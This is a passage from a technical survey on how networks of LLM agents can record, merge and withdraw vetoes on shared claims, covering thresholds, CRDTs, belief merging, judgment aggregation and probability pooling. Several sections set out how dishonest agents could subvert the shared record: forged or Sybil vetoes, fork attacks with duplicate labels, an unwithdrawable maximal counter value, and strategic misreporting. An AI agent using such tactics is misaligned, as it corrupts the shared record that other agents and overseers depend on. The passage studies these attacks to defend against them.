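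Another low-overhead method is to timestamp vetoes and withdrawals and let the later one win. Yu and Rostad note that machines with faster clocks then tend to win more often, though clock speed has no bearing on whether an objection should stand.

Numbered epochs are a blunter way to withdraw vetoes. The record carries an epoch number e and the set V of vetoes filed in that epoch. When two copies have different epochs, the merge keeps the higher epoch and its vetoes. When the epochs are equal, it takes the union of the vetoes. The outcome is always the highest epoch anyone has reached, with all the vetoes filed in it, so the order of merging doesn't matter. Starting epoch e + 1 with an empty V withdraws every earlier veto at once, which would be useful if a broken checksum tool had filed hundreds of false vetoes overnight. But it also discards the sound vetoes, including any still on their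 way. If D files a veto in epoch 4 while C is starting epoch 5, the merge drops D's veto, and D has to notice and file it again. Anyone who may start an epoch can also erase every objection, which is arguably a greater power than the veto. Giving each claim its own epoch would limit the damage, because a new epoch would erase only the vetoes on that claim.

The agents can also decide on a withdrawal together before any of them applies it. C would then learn about the missing files first, as long as D took part in the decision or had told someone who did. A coordinated decision can be final, which none of the other methods allows, but the agents have to wait for one another, and the wait can grow long if some of them are malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes systems in which a leader makes a proposal and the other agents vote on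 it. If the proposal fails, a new leader starts the process again, so several bad leaders in a row multiply the delay, and each attempt requires more slow calls to language models.

If a veto can be withdrawn without coordination, it is no longer final. A withdrawal may already be on its way, so an exclusion is as provisional as an admission, and the CALM theorem implies that agents cannot safely treat either as final without coordinating. This is tolerable in the backup case because the agents can keep last week's copy for as long as a veto stands.

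### Who may veto

An agent that made an honest mistake will probably withdraw its veto when it finds out, but a dishonest agent won't. The system therefore also needs to limit who can veto.

An authority list states which agents may veto which kinds of claim. For example, the checksum agent might have authority over claims about backups but not invoices. All the agents must apply the same list, so changing it requires care. Suppose an administrator removes D from the list while a veto from D is in transit. The designer must decide whether the veto counts, even though neither message clearly came first. Each veto could name the version of the list in force when it was filed, but then a dishonest D could keep citing the old version. Changes to the list are rare and affect many claims at once, so they are probably worth a coordinated decision.

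A list doesn't help if any agent can label its message "from the checksum agent". Digital signatures prevent this impersonation. Each agent signs its vetoes with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check is a fixed computation on the veto's contents, so all copies get the same answer. The signature has to cover the claim's key and the veto's label as well as the objection, or somebody could attach a genuine signature to a different claim. Even then, it proves only that the holder of the private key signed the objection, which may still be false.

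### Requiring several vetoers

A rule can guard against a false but properly signed veto by requiring more than one veto. In a k-of-n veto, the list names n agents, and the rule excludes a claim when at least k of them have signed vetoes against it. The number of agents that support the claim still doesn't matter.

Records merge as easily under this rule as under a single veto. Let S(b) be the set of listed agents whose signed vetoes against claim b are in the record. Agents still merge their records by union, and count the members of S(b) only when they read the result. S(b) contains each signer once, so resending a veto doesn't change the count. Merging never removes a veto, so S(b) can gain members but never lose them. The condition "at least k distinct listed agents have vetoed b" is therefore monotone, meaning that once it is true it stays true. Agents that have received the same vetoes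 reach the same verdict. If signers can withdraw their vetoes, copies of the record still converge, but S(b) can shrink and the exclusion becomes provisional again.

To choose k, let f be the greatest number of dishonest vetoers the system should withstand, whether they lie for their own reasons or because they were bribed. Assume for now that honest vetoers make no mistakes, so every honest vetoer objects to all false claims and no true ones.

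- The f dishonest agents may all veto a true claim. They must not be able to exclude it by themselves, so k > f.
- The f dishonest agents may all stay silent about a false claim. The n − f honest agents must be able to exclude it without them, so k ≤ n − f.

Together these give f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f, so a suitable k exists only if n is at least 2f + 1.

With five agents (n = 5), two of them dishonest (f = 2), blocking a backup must take exactly three vetoes (k = 3). If k were 2, the two dishonest agents could block a sound backup. If k were 4, the three honest agents could not stop a corrupt backup from counting as complete. With only four agents, two of them dishonest, no threshold works, because k would have to be both greater than 2 and at most 2. If a single agent can block a backup (k = 1), the rule is safe only when no agent is dishonest (f = 0).

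At the smallest permissible panel size, n = 2f + 1, the threshold k is f + 1, a bare majority of the listed vetoers. So a veto that withstands as many liars as possible is a majority vote within the panel, although agents outside the panel still can't outvote it. A larger panel allows a choice of thresholds. With ten vetoers and at most two liars, k can be anything from 3 to 8, so a designer who wants a minority to be able to block claims can choose 3.

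If up to m honest agents may wrongly object to a true claim, and up to m may wrongly stay silent about a false one, then k must be greater than f + m and at most n − f − m, so n must be at least 2f + 2m + 1. Five vetoers with k = 3 can tolerate one liar and one honest mistake, but not two liars and one mistake. Agents that run on the same model and read the same log may well be wrong together, like the panel Ji tested. In that case m could be as large as the number of honest agents, and no threshold would help.

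The threshold also takes power away from a lone specialist. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the checksum agent can't exclude anything until two other vetoers have repeated its check or accepted its evidence. For a checksum, this does little harm beyond the delay. The harm would be serious if only one agent could inspect the evidence, because a correct objection might never reach the threshold.

This arithmetic counts agents, but the record contains signatures. If anyone could join the list by creating a new key, one dishonest agent could create three and satisfy k = 3 alone, which is called a Sybil attack. The derivation therefore needs authenticated membership, meaning a fixed list of n keys, each tied to one known agent. A stolen key counts towards f because the thief controls that vetoer. Nobody can tell from the signatures, though, whether one operator runs three of the listed agents.

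### When an agent tells different agents different things

Besides signing false vetoes, a dishonest agent can stay silent, collude or send conflicting messages to different recipients. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all. Jo and Park call sending conflicting messages a fork attack and present a system, DecentLLMs, meant to withstand it. Worker agents answer a question, and evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. The system then combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores.

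For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If four evaluators give 18 and one gives 0, the combined score is 18, so one malicious evaluator can't ruin a good answer's score. A checksum agent that gave 0 for an excellent reason would have no more effect. Robust averaging protects a group against lone objectors by ignoring them, so it is unsuitable wherever a lone objector may be right. Jo and Park also assume that most evaluators are honest, although their formula is slightly stricter and would allow only one Byzantine evaluator out of five.

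Sending a veto to only some agents does little harm to a record that merges by union. If D sends a veto only to P, P passes it on to Q at their next merge. Using the same label for two different vetoes does more harm. Suppose D sends P a veto of the backup claim and sends Q a veto of a claim about the mail server, and labels both vetoes D1. When P and Q compare labels to see what each is missing, both already have a D1, so neither sends its version to the other. Their records now differ permanently, even though P and Q both followed the protocol.

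DecentLLMs prevents this with a reliable broadcast, a protocol that ensures all honest agents accept the same message from a given sender. The version Jo and Park use needs a network with a known maximum delay. Byzantine-tolerant CRDTs avoid that requirement by labelling each update with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the update's contents that in practice no other update shares. D's two vetoes then have different labels, and P and Q exchange both. Each update also lists the hashes of earlier updates its author had seen, so a recipient can tell when one is missing and ask for it. Every honest agent applies the same fixed validity test and discards any update that fails.

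With these additions, honest agents converge no matter how many agents are dishonest, as long as the honest ones can reach one another. The bound n ≥ 2f + 1 concerns whether the verdict is right, not whether agents converge. A Byzantine-tolerant CRDT will spread even a false veto to every honest agent.

Causal lengths are vulnerable to dishonest agents because nothing forces an agent to raise the number by only one. If the system stores the number in 64 bits, a dishonest agent can send the largest possible value, 2⁶⁴ − 1. That value is odd, so the veto stands, and no agent can raise the number further to withdraw the veto. If each agent has its own signed number, a dishonest agent can do this only to its own veto.

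### Misreporting to steer the result

An agent can also obey the protocol but misreport its beliefs to bring the group's conclusion closer to its own. Researchers on belief merging call a merge strategy-proof if no agent can get a result it likes better by misreporting, even when it knows what everyone else will report. In voting theory, every single-winner procedure that meets some basic conditions is open to manipulation unless one voter is a dictator (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem). Belief merging can escape this result, but only for some merge rules and under some assumptions about what an agent wants.

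*The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2011) gives an example of a lie that benefits the liar. Three friends are planning a holiday. A plan answers three yes-or-no questions (a long holiday, the seaside, the mountains), so 110 means a long holiday at the seaside but not in the mountains. Marie accepts 000, 001 and 111, Alain accepts 001 and 110, and Pierre accepts 000 and 110. For each plan, the merge counts how many answers would have to change to reach each friend's nearest acceptable plan, adds the three counts and keeps the plans with the lowest total.

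If everyone is honest, 000, 001 and 110 tie with a total of 1. Marie doesn't accept 110, but its total is low partly because it differs in only one answer from 111, which she does accept. If she hides that she accepts 111, the total for 110 rises to 2, leaving only 000 and 001. She accepts both, so the lie guarantees her a result she accepts.

Measuring closeness makes manipulation possible, because accepting one plan lends partial support to similar plans. If the merge counts only whether an agent accepts a plan exactly, Everaere and colleagues prove that it is strategy-proof for every way of combining the counts that they permit. The proof covers three measures of an agent's satisfaction: whether any surviving plan is acceptable to it, whether all of them are, and what share of them is. If satisfaction instead depends on how close the result is to the agent's own view, the proof does not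 apply, and the standard versions of the same merge can be manipulated even if each agent accepts just one plan.

*Disjunctive Merging*, by Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, contains the result nearest to a k-of-n veto. It studies quota merging, in which a possible world survives if at least a set number of agents accept it. (If all the agents accept some worlds in common, only those survive.) With five agents and a quota of 3, a world drops out once three agents reject it, so this is a 3-of-5 veto on worlds. The paper proves that quota merging is strategy-proof under the same three measures. Outside the unanimous case, this is because a false report can only withhold support from a world the agent accepts or add support to one it rejects, and neither improves the result for that agent.

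Quota merging can exclude every world, which makes the merged beliefs inconsistent. In an example with four agents, a quota of 2 leaves three worlds and a quota of 3 leaves none. Using the highest quota that leaves at least one world avoids this. It is also strategy-proof, because it amounts to counting each world's exact acceptances and keeping the worlds with the most. But the threshold then depends on what everyone reports. A new report in favour of an excluded world can raise its count to match the highest and readmit it, so an agent can't treat an exclusion as final.

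In *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*, Chopra, Ghose and Meyer study a merge rule closer to a graded veto. Each source ranks every possible world from 0, the most plausible, to an agreed worst rank. Their "max" merge gives each world the worst rank any source assigned it, so a single source can make a world as implausible as it likes. They prove that a source that wants the merged ranks to be as close as possible to its own cannot gain by misreporting or abstaining.

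The proof considers each world separately. Suppose one source honestly ranks a world at 2 and another ranks it at 4, so the merged rank is the maximum, 4. The first source would prefer a lower merged rank, but it can't bring the maximum down, and reporting more than 4 would only raise it. If the first source's honest rank is instead 5, the highest, the merged rank is already 5 and the source has nothing to gain by misreporting. More trusting rules can let a source gain this way. One such rule takes the lowest rank plus one whenever sources disagree. If two sources honestly report 1 and 2, the merged rank is 2, but the first source can report 0 and get the 1 it wanted.

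These strategy-proofness theorems offer less protection against a dishonest veto than their name suggests, because they assume that an agent wants the group to share its sincere beliefs. A saboteur who wants the group to reject a sound backup can give the worst rank to every world in which the backup is sound, and the max merge will adopt that rank. The rule is strategy-proof partly because the most severe objection always prevails, so a severe objector never needs to exaggerate. Limiting a saboteur's influence requires a threshold such as k > f.

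Chopra and colleagues also extend their result to coalitions, but they count a coalition as gaining only if no member ends up further from its honest rank on any world and at least one member ends up closer on some world. The theorem therefore does not cover agents that would accept a slightly worse result on one question for a much better one on another.

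## How does a veto act on connected or uncertain beliefs?

The vetoes described so far act on one claim at a time, but claims imply and contradict one another, and agents hold many of them with less than full confidence. A veto may therefore have no effect, because agents can still infer the excluded claim from others, or it may remove more than its author intended.

### Blocking a conclusion but not its premises

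Let p be the claim "every file is in the archive" and q the claim "the archived files are undamaged". A backup is usable if both hold, so "the backup is usable" amounts to "p and q". Three agents judge the claims as follows:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains that Kornhauser and Sager noticed the same problem in courts. In a panel of three judges, a majority may find that a contract forbade an action and a majority may find that the defendant did it, while a majority also finds her not liable.

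Now suppose agent 2 vetoes "p and q" and nobody vetoes p or q. The admitted set is {p, q}, and any agent that reads it can conclude in one step that the backup is usable. The vetoed claim is no longer in the record, but it is still in the record's deductive closure, the set of everything that follows logically from the admitted claims.

A court can avoid the paradox by voting only on the premises and deriving the verdict from them, but in the backup case this would overturn agent 2's veto. It can also vote only on the verdict, which leaves it with no settled view of p or q. Or it can take the claims in a fixed order and make each decision fit the earlier ones. If the agents start with "p and q", they reject it, accept p and must then reject q. If they first decide p and q separately, they accept both and must then accept "p and q", so the veto fails. The merge rule therefore has to specify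 the order, because if each agent used the order in which claims reached it, agents with identical records could reach opposite verdicts.

Merging can also produce conclusions that nobody proposed. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) gives an example in which one agent believes a and "if b then c", another believes a and b, and a third believes that a is false. Nobody disputes b or "if b then c", so the merged beliefs imply c, although no agent could have inferred c alone. An agent that knew c to be false might not think to veto it, since nobody had asserted it.

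### Nogoods, and which premise to drop

Truth maintenance systems, which AI researchers developed from the late 1970s, keep track of the reasons behind a program's conclusions. They record objections to combinations of claims as well as to single claims. In Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, the program stores each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. When its reasoning reaches a contradiction, it records the assumptions responsible as a nogood, which is a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and rules out every combination that contains them all.

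In the backup case, agent 2's veto on "p and q" would become the nogood {p, q}. An agent could then rely on p or q, but not both. But the system has to find every set of claims that implies the vetoed conclusion. If the record also contains r, "a full restore from this archive worked", and the system treats r as proof that the backup is usable, it needs a second nogood, {r}. Without it, agents can still reach the conclusion through r.

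Nogoods merge as easily as ordinary vetoes, because agents can take the union of their lists. However, the nogood {p, q} does not determine which claim an agent reading the record should give up. A maximal consistent subset is a set of claims from the record that contains no contradiction but would if any other claim from the record were added. With only p and q in the record, there are two such subsets, {p} and {q}, and logic provides no reason to prefer either. With nogoods {p, q} and {q, r}, an agent can drop q alone or drop both p and r. Dropping q removes fewer claims, but q might have the best evidence of the three.

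*Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews ways to choose between maximal consistent subsets based on the agents behind them. One method keeps the subsets that are compatible with the beliefs of the most agents. This gives a definite answer more often, but it relies on counting supporters, which a veto is meant to override.

A more cautious rule admits only the claims that appear in every maximal consistent subset, so here it would drop both p and q. The rule converges because every copy with the same claims and nogoods gets the same result. If another agent later finds a damaged file and vetoes q individually, the only remaining maximal consistent subset is {p}, so p comes back. A new veto can therefore readmit a claim, whereas under the simplest veto rule it could only shrink the admitted set. Only a claim that someone has vetoed individually stays out permanently.

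The result also depends on how agents divide their claims. *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives an example that fits the backup well. If one agent files p and q separately and another files "q is false", both maximal consistent subsets contain p, so p survives. If the first agent instead files the single claim "p and q", the objection to q also removes p. Agents that split their claims into small parts therefore lose less to each objection.

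### Constraints as vetoes written into the rule

Belief merging avoids this dependence on wording by working with possible worlds. A world assigns true or false to every basic claim, and an agent's beliefs, K, are represented by the worlds in which they are all true. A profile E lists every agent's beliefs, including repeats. An integrity constraint μ is a condition the merged beliefs must satisfy, such as a physical law or a budget. A merging operator Δ takes E and μ and returns the merged beliefs, Δ_μ(E).

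Konieczny and Pino Pérez state nine postulates for such operators, numbered IC0 to IC8. Five of them bear directly on vetoes:

- IC0: the merged beliefs imply μ.
- IC1: if μ is consistent, so are the merged beliefs.
- IC2: if all the agents' beliefs are consistent with one another and with μ, the merge simply combines them.
- IC3: logically equivalent inputs give equivalent results, whichever agent holds which beliefs.
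- IC4: when two agents' beliefs both satisfy μ, the result cannot be compatible with one agent's beliefs and incompatible with the other's.

IC0 turns the constraint μ into a veto, because no number of agents can restore a world that μ forbids. An optional postulate, Maj, requires a group's merged view under μ to prevail if enough copies of that group join the profile. Since that view must already satisfy μ, a majority can decide only what the constraint leaves open.

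IC3 and IC4 also prevent a particular agent from holding a veto. A merge operator that always favoured the checksum agent's beliefs over a log reader's would violate IC4. For the failed checksum to act as a veto, somebody would have to decide to add it to μ.

In an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, four co-owners of a block of flats are considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, under the constraint that building two or more raises the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the rent increase. The third wants nothing built and no increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase.

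One way to merge the owners' wishes is to count the answers that must change, as in the holiday example in the previous section. Without the constraint, the best world has all three facilities and no rent increase, for a total of 3. Three of the four owners accept this world, but the constraint forbids it. The best permitted world has all three facilities and a higher rent, for a total of 5.

Arbitration, another merge, is designed to avoid leaving any one owner very dissatisfied. It selects either the tennis court alone or the car park alone, with no rent increase. None of the four owners finds either plan acceptable, so this merge can override even a unanimous veto. Everaere and colleagues point out that such compromises suit a couple planning an evening out but could be dangerous for doctors prescribing treatments, since mixing two prescriptions may harm the patient. They propose a postulate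 under which, if the constraint permits any world that at least one agent allows, the merge may select only such worlds. A shared record of facts seems closer to the doctors' case.

A constraint is also stronger than a minimal veto. If μ is "not both p and q", the merged beliefs include the claim that the backup is unusable, whereas a minimal veto would only stop agents from asserting that it is usable. In the theory of belief change, contraction means giving up a belief without adopting its negation, while revision means accepting new information and removing whatever conflicts with it. When several objections apply at once, constraints can contradict one another, whereas vetoes that only remove claims cannot. For example, if μ requires p, requires q and forbids both together, no world satisfies it, and IC1 no longer guarantees a consistent result.

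### A small merge that fails one of the laws

The merge of the three agents' judgments of p and q is small enough to work through in full. In the table, 10 stands for the world where p is true and q is false. Each agent allows exactly one world, and each entry is the number of claims on which that world differs from the row's world.

| World | Agent 1 (11) | Agent 2 (10) | Agent 3 (01) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
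| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 01 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 00 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Without a constraint, the merge selects 11 and the group believes the backup is usable. If μ forbids 11, then 10 and 01 tie, and the group believes that exactly one of p and q is true. The constraint blocks the conclusion that the backup is usable, but the merge does not determine which premise is false.

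The result also depends on which claims are treated as basic. If "the backup is usable" is added as a third basic claim, and μ requires only that it be true exactly when p and q are both true, the totals for the four permitted worlds become 4, 4, 4 and 5. The merge then no longer favours a usable backup over one with a single fault, even though no agent's beliefs have changed.

When two agents merge their beliefs directly, this method is commutative, because addition is. It is also idempotent, because the worlds an agent allows are at distance 0 from its own beliefs. But it is not associative, as pairwise merging without a constraint shows:

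1. If agents 1 and 2 merge first, 11 and 10 tie, so they believe p and have no view on q. Merging this result with agent 3's beliefs makes 11 and 01 tie, so the group ends up believing q with no view on p.
2. If agents 2 and 3 merge first, all four worlds tie and they have no view at all. Merging this result with agent 1's beliefs leaves only 11, so the group believes both p and q.

A distance-based merge therefore fails the same way an average does, and storing the labelled reports fixes it too. Without the labels, a repeated message could change the result. If agent 3's report counted twice, 11 and 01 would tie at 3 and the group would lose its belief in p.

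Every copy also has to use the same constraint. Agents can store individual constraints in another growing set and require all of them to hold, so the merge is again a union.

### An operator that obeys all three laws

*Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* (Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann, 2003) defines a fusion operator that is commutative, associative and idempotent. Its agents compare worlds by likelihood, and x ≺ y means there is reason to think world x more likely than world y. An agent has no opinion if neither x ≺ y nor y ≺ x holds, and a conflict if both hold. The distinction matters because a group with no preference between two films can sensibly adopt a passer-by's choice, while a group that is split over them should hesitate.

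Each agent gets its opinions from a set of sources, each with a credibility rank. Fusing two agents means taking the union of their sources, which is why the three laws hold. To compute the combined beliefs, the operator first keeps an opinion about two worlds if some source holds it and no higher-ranked source has an opinion about them. It then adds whatever follows by transitivity, so x ≺ y and y ≺ z give x ≺ z.

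A high rank works like a veto. Suppose the checksum agent has rank 2 and the log readers have rank 1. If the checksum agent thinks the backup is more likely corrupt than sound, its opinion prevails no matter how many log readers disagree. If it has no opinion, the log readers' view stands.

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann's example is a space robot that has lost contact with a feedback system on Earth. A technician knows that the system has crashed. The system's programmer insists that her code cannot fail, and a manager has outdated information that the system is working. If all three have equal rank, the result is a conflict over every belief. If the technician ranks above the other two, the robot correctly learns that the system has crashed. It also learns that the programmer and the manager disagree about whether the robot's data would have caused an overload if the system had been working.

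To keep its algebraic properties, the operator leaves conflicts between equally ranked sources unresolved. It also ignores how many sources support an opinion, so a thousand sources against one produce the same conflict as one against one. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann add a version with voting, but agents must then store the identities of the supporting sources to avoid counting them twice.

All the agents must also share one ranking and attach a rank to each opinion. If one agent thinks x more likely and another thinks y more likely, their opinions alone do not determine which should prevail. For the basic operator, it is enough to store the rank of the best source for each opinion, which takes much less space than storing every source. But comparing worlds in pairs is practical only for small problems, because twenty yes-or-no claims give about a million worlds and a trillion ordered pairs.

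As a precaution for connected claims, the design discards inferred opinions before fusing and infers them again afterwards. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann give an example of the problem this avoids. Two low-ranked sources disagree about whether b is more likely than a and c, and chaining their opinions together creates a conflict about how a compares with c. A higher-ranked source then settles how b compares with both, but has no opinion about a versus c. If the system has stored the inferred conflict, that conflict remains, even though no source ever compared a with c and the higher-ranked source has overruled the opinions that produced it. A veto record has the same weakness if agents file their inferences as independent claims, because vetoing a premise would not remove the conclusions they had already drawn from it.

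### The oligarchy theorem

Vetoes also turn up in judgment aggregation when nobody has designed them. This field studies rules that turn individual judgments on connected claims into group judgments, and its best-known theorems start from these conditions:

- The rule accepts every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments (universal domain).
- The group's judgment on a claim depends only on the agents' judgments on that claim (independence).
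- The group accepts any claim that every agent accepts (unanimity).
- The group's judgments are consistent, and complete in the sense that the group accepts either each claim or its negation.

If the claims are sufficiently connected, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always copies one particular agent. *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* presents p, q, "p and q" and their negations as sufficiently connected, but this cannot be right, because a rule that gives every agent a veto meets all the conditions the paper lists without a dictator. The rule accepts each of p, q and "p and q" only if all the agents accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The result is consistent because all the agents accept "p and q" exactly when they all accept p and all accept q.

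Adding the claim "p or q" makes this rule produce a contradiction. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all accept "p or q", so the group must accept it too. But the agents are not unanimous about p or about q, so the rule also accepts "not p" and "not q", which together contradict "p or q". This happens because the rule treats the lack of unanimous support for a claim as proof that the claim is false.

Dropping completeness, which lets the group stay silent on some claims, does not help very much. Dietrich and List show this in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*. They keep the weaker requirement of deductive closure, so the group accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted. With universal domain, independence, unanimity and sufficiently connected claims, the only possible rules are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group accepts a claim exactly when every member of a fixed, non-empty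 set of agents accepts it, so each member can block any claim. If all three agents are members, the group accepts "p or q" and stays silent on p, q and "p and q". If only agents 1 and 2 are members, it also accepts p.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proved an earlier version in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences* (2006). In his version, the group accepts a claim whenever the members all accept it, but acceptance by other combinations of agents may sometimes be enough too.

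The vetoes are easiest to explain if the same sets of agents can get any claim accepted, which the connections between claims help to ensure. Call a set of agents winning if the group accepts a claim whenever exactly those agents accept it. Suppose S and T are winning sets, exactly the agents in S accept p, and exactly the agents in T accept q. The group then accepts both claims, so deductive closure forces it to accept "p and q". Exactly the agents in both S and T accept that conjunction, so the overlap of S and T is also winning. Repeating this step gives a smallest winning set contained in all the others, and consistency with unanimity prevents it from being empty. The group cannot accept a claim unless everyone in that smallest set accepts it, so each of them has a veto. Majority rule among three agents violates deductive closure because if agents 1 and 2 accept p and agents 1 and 3 accept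 q, the group accepts both claims but rejects the conjunction, which only agent 1 accepts.

The same argument shows that requiring several vetoes can break deductive closure. Under the 3-of-5 rule from the previous section, suppose two agents object to p and two others object to q. Neither claim has three vetoes, so the record admits both. But all four agents object to "p and q", so the rule excludes it. Any threshold above one can fail like this, and a threshold of one gives no protection against a dishonest vetoer. A designer who wants both deductive closure and resistance to false vetoes therefore has to give up independence and let objections to one claim affect others, as nogoods do.

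Dietrich and Mongin (2007) show that even when a group judges only the premises separately and derives everything else, a dictatorship or oligarchy over the premises can still result, depending on how the premises are connected with one another and with other claims. For some sets of claims, a group can avoid individual vetoes altogether. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, characterize these sets for the case where the group's judgments must be complete and consistent.

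The theorem provides only limited support for designed vetoes. An oligarch can block any claim, including "the backup is corrupt", whereas the checksum agent might have authority over only one kind of claim and have to present evidence. The theorem also assumes that every agent judges every claim, but real agents often abstain. It concerns only the form of the rule, so it gives no reason to think that oligarchs are well informed or that their objections are correct.

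A designer could also require only consistency, not deductive closure. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment aggregation with consistency alone*, note that the earlier impossibility theorems do not apply in that case. They prove a new one, that a rule must be dictatorial if it is neutral between accepting and rejecting each claim and the claims are mildly connected. A veto rule is not neutral, because one objection excludes a claim while one supporting report cannot guarantee its admission. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, but agents may still be able to derive an excluded claim from the admitted ones.

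### Pooling probabilities

Agents that report probabilities can combine them by linear pooling, which takes a weighted average. If agent i gives world x the probability Pᵢ(x) and has weight wᵢ, with weights adding up to 1, the pooled probability is

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x).

Geometric pooling multiplies the reports instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

P(x) = P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ ÷ Z,

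where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1.

Suppose three equally weighted agents give the claim "the backup is sound" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01. Their average is 0.57. For the geometric result, it is easiest to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p). The odds are 9, 4 and 1/99, their product is about 0.36, and the cube root of that is about 0.71. Converting back gives a probability of about 0.42. The two methods separate further as the third agent becomes more certain that the backup is bad:

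| Third agent's report | Linear result | Geometric result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.570 | 0.42 |
| 0.001 | 0.567 | 0.25 |
| 0.000001 | 0.567 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.567 | 0 |

In geometric pooling, a single report of 0 acts as a veto because it makes the whole product 0. Giving that agent a smaller positive weight doesn't change this, since 0 raised to any positive power is still 0, and neither does adding a thousand reports of 0.9. Linear pooling gives 0 only if every agent with positive weight reports 0. (Statisticians call the weaker property that a unanimous 0 stays 0 "zero preservation", and both methods have it.) If one agent reports 0 and another reports 1, geometric pooling gives 0 to both the claim and its negation, so it produces no result.

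Later evidence cannot undo the zero. When an agent learns E, it updates its belief in a claim H by conditioning:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) ÷ P(E).

New evidence can't raise a probability of 0 through conditioning. In the formula P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), the numerator can't exceed P(H), so if P(H) is 0, the result is 0 for any E with positive probability. If P(E) is 0, the formula is undefined. Once a veto has set the pooled probability that a backup is sound to 0, even a successful restore of the whole backup would leave it there. The system can recover only by replacing the mistaken report and pooling the original reports again, which is impossible if it kept only the pooled number.

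Geometric pooling has the important advantage that when agents share evidence, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose all three agents learn something that is ten times as likely if the backup is sound as if it isn't, so each multiplies its odds by 10. With the original reports of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, geometric pooling gives about 0.88 in either order. Linear pooling gives 0.93 if they pool first and 0.69 if they update first, so agents that receive the same information in different orders can disagree.

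Probabilities over whole worlds also handle connected claims more smoothly than nogoods do, because nobody has to choose which premise to drop. Suppose the worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00, labelled by the truth values of p and q, have pooled probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. If a veto sets 11 to 0 and the others are rescaled, p falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and q from 0.75 to 0.375. With geometric pooling, though, the agents have to agree in advance on which worlds to distinguish, because the choice can change the result. If two equally weighted agents give three worlds the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), pooling first and then adding the probabilities of the first two worlds gives 0.575, while adding first and then pooling gives 0.6.

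An agent may report a low probability because it lacks knowledge, not because it objects. In *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, Kostka and Chudziak consider a group of language models in which one has outdated knowledge and cannot distinguish some of the possibilities. It has to give those possibilities equal probabilities, even if newer evidence favours one of them. The paper's method averages the agents' reports into a target and lets each agent move only towards the version of the target that it can represent. In a small numerical simulation, the outdated agent almost exactly matched its own version but remained measurably further from the full target. A veto rule should not treat that remaining gap as a considered rejection, because it reflected missing knowledge.

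The method also mixes a small uniform distribution into the target, which keeps the probability of every world above 0. With eight worlds and a mixing share of 0.01, each world gets at least 0.00125. Even without this floor, a single report of 0 would not act as a veto, because the method uses an average. In geometric pooling, a similar floor has a much larger effect if the system applies it to each report before multiplying.

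Suppose the system treats any report below 0.01 as 0.01. A report of 0 then has odds of 1/99, and three equally weighted supporters at 0.9 push the pooled probability above one half, because 9³ is greater than 99. With a floor of one in a million, seven are needed. The floor turns the veto into a penalty of fixed size, which enough support can outweigh and later evidence can reverse. This makes sense if the objecting agent is sometimes wrong, and the floor could reflect how often it is wrong. But supporters who have all read the same log could then outweigh a correct checksum. If a failed checksum should exclude the claim, it is safer to record it as a separate, labelled veto than as a probability of 0, because the agent that issued the veto can then withdraw it without reconstructing the pooled probability.

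## Which agent memory systems already work this way?

An agent memory system stores what agents have observed or concluded for them or other agents to use later. Many of these systems have no way to record an objection. When two entries conflict, they keep the newer one or have a language model combine them, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemTX*. Three systems from 2026 come closer to a deterministic veto. In StateFuse, a single retraction can exclude a claim however many agents repeat it. In MELD, only an agent with enough authority can exclude a claim. In LatticeMind, a claim can lose to one with stronger evidence, and a language model handles the cases that fixed rules don't settle.

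### StateFuse: retractions that cover later copies

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a memory made of operations that nobody can edit after writing them. Each operation adds evidence or a claim, retracts a claim, or records a decision. Two agents merge their memories by taking the union of their operations, so the convergence proof for the simplest veto also applies here. Volkov and colleagues present this merge as standard and say their contribution is how agents read and correct the merged memory.

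Each claim has a key, such as "project, deadline, date", a value, such as 25 March, and two identifiers. The claim ID is unique to each assertion, so two agents' assertions of the same thing have different IDs. The software computes the claim reference from the key and value, so assertions with the same key and value share it. A retraction can use either identifier.

Let O be the set of operations an agent holds and C(O) the claims in it. Let R_id(O) and R_ref(O) be the IDs and references that retractions in O name. The active claims are then

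A(O) = {c in C(O) : id(c) is not in R_id(O) and ref(c) is not in R_ref(O)}.

This is the formula B = C \ V with two sets of vetoes, and the result again doesn't depend on the number of supporters. In the backup dispute, if the checksum agent retracts one log reader's report by ID, the other log reader's identical report stays active. If it retracts by reference, both reports become inactive, and so does any later report with the same key and value, even if the retraction reaches a machine before the reports do.

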